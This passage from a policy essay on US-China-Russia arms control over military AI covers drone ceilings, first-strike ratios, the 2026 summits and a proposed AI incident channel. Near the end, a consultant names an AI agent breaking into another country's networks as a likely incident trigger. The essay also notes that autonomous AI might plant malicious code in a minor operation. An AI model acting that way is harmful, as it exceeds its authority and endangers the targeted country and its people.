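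The argument about catching up is reasonable for limits on research or compute but much weaker for limits on machines, since a ceiling on interceptors or large undersea drones would not slow the development of any American model. The argument about cheating has some force because an American engineer who exposed a forbidden project could turn to newspapers and courts, while an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory could not. But Dodge and Hochberg infer Beijing's intentions from its conduct under trade agreements and from what other governments did. That is weak evidence that China would break a limit it also needed, since its own ability to retaliate would depend on American compliance.

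Their alternative would also work only for a limited time. They cite estimates that the West's control of key technologies will last five to ten years, though they say the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing those estimates. They also say restricted chips already reach China through smuggling and rented cloud servers. If the advantage will fade within a decade, the United States has a reason to bargain while it still has something to offer. In the meantime, denial would widen the gap, giving China more reason to fear a disarming strike.

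### Russia and the other nuclear states

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave out Russia, which has the largest nuclear force besides the American one. Russia's AI industry lags behind both of theirs, so Russia would benefit from a limit on AI that hunts for missiles and submarines, but it has less to give up in return. It would probably have to offer something else, such as limits on its warheads or its Poseidon torpedo.

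Equal ceilings are also harder to set among three major powers. If the United States, China and Russia each accepted the draft clause's ceiling of 20 undersea drones, one rival could follow four of ten American missile submarines, but two working together could follow eight, exposing the United States to a joint attack. On the earlier example's assumptions, the first-strike ratio of the rival that suffered American retaliation would fall from 0.63 to 0.32. Washington might therefore ask for 40 drones, enough to match both rivals. But it could then send all 40 after ten Chinese submarines, lowering its own ratio against China to 0.32 and exposing China to an American attack. Exclusion areas would work better with a third power, because every hunter would have to stay out, no matter how many states owned them.

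Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but announced no new arms control agreement. All three could eventually use the dialogue to discuss AI that threatens nuclear forces.

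In 1972 Semenov cited British and French submarines to justify a higher Soviet ceiling, and Moscow or Beijing could make the same argument about allied drones and sensors. A cap on American and Chinese systems would not help Pakistan, whose main worry is India, and Beijing might resist a cap that restrained China but not India.

### The official record

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Like other rules about a state's own launch decisions, the statement does not protect the rival's forces.

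Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. Before the Washington summit later that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two leaders nevertheless agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was to take place by November according to the White House, and in November according to the Chinese text.

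Bessent set a modest agenda for the November talks. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. In a speech on 10 November, he also described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI when they met on 19 November, and Bessent described it the next day. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version would let AI act alone in a minor operation, which could include planting malicious code in a rival's network. Without a text, neither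 government can hold the other to the stricter version.

The leaders' meeting was separate from the officials' dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news group UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round and said preparations were under way within the trade talks. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day or, if they did, what they achieved.

### Confidence-building, not arms control

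Lonergan argues that the dialogue and incident channel in the September agreement are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement. Her classification fits Bessent's description of the aim as more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

Her classification helps explain why the state that is ahead accepted them. The channel does not require the United States to give up any submarines, interceptors or chips, but it can reduce the chance that either government mistakes an accident for an attack. The proposals by Sisson and Jiang would go further by restricting attacks on nuclear command.

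Much of the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end, which the governments had not settled by November. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into the other country's networks would be a likely trigger. A high threshold might exclude the small intrusions that are easiest to misread, while a low one could reveal weaknesses in a country's defences. As Daley stresses, a notice also helps only if both governments value the warning.

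McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If so, a cap on military systems would need more political will. It would also need a different forum, because Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the dialogue, are economic officials, and a limit on interceptors or submarine hunting would need the consent of the armed forces.
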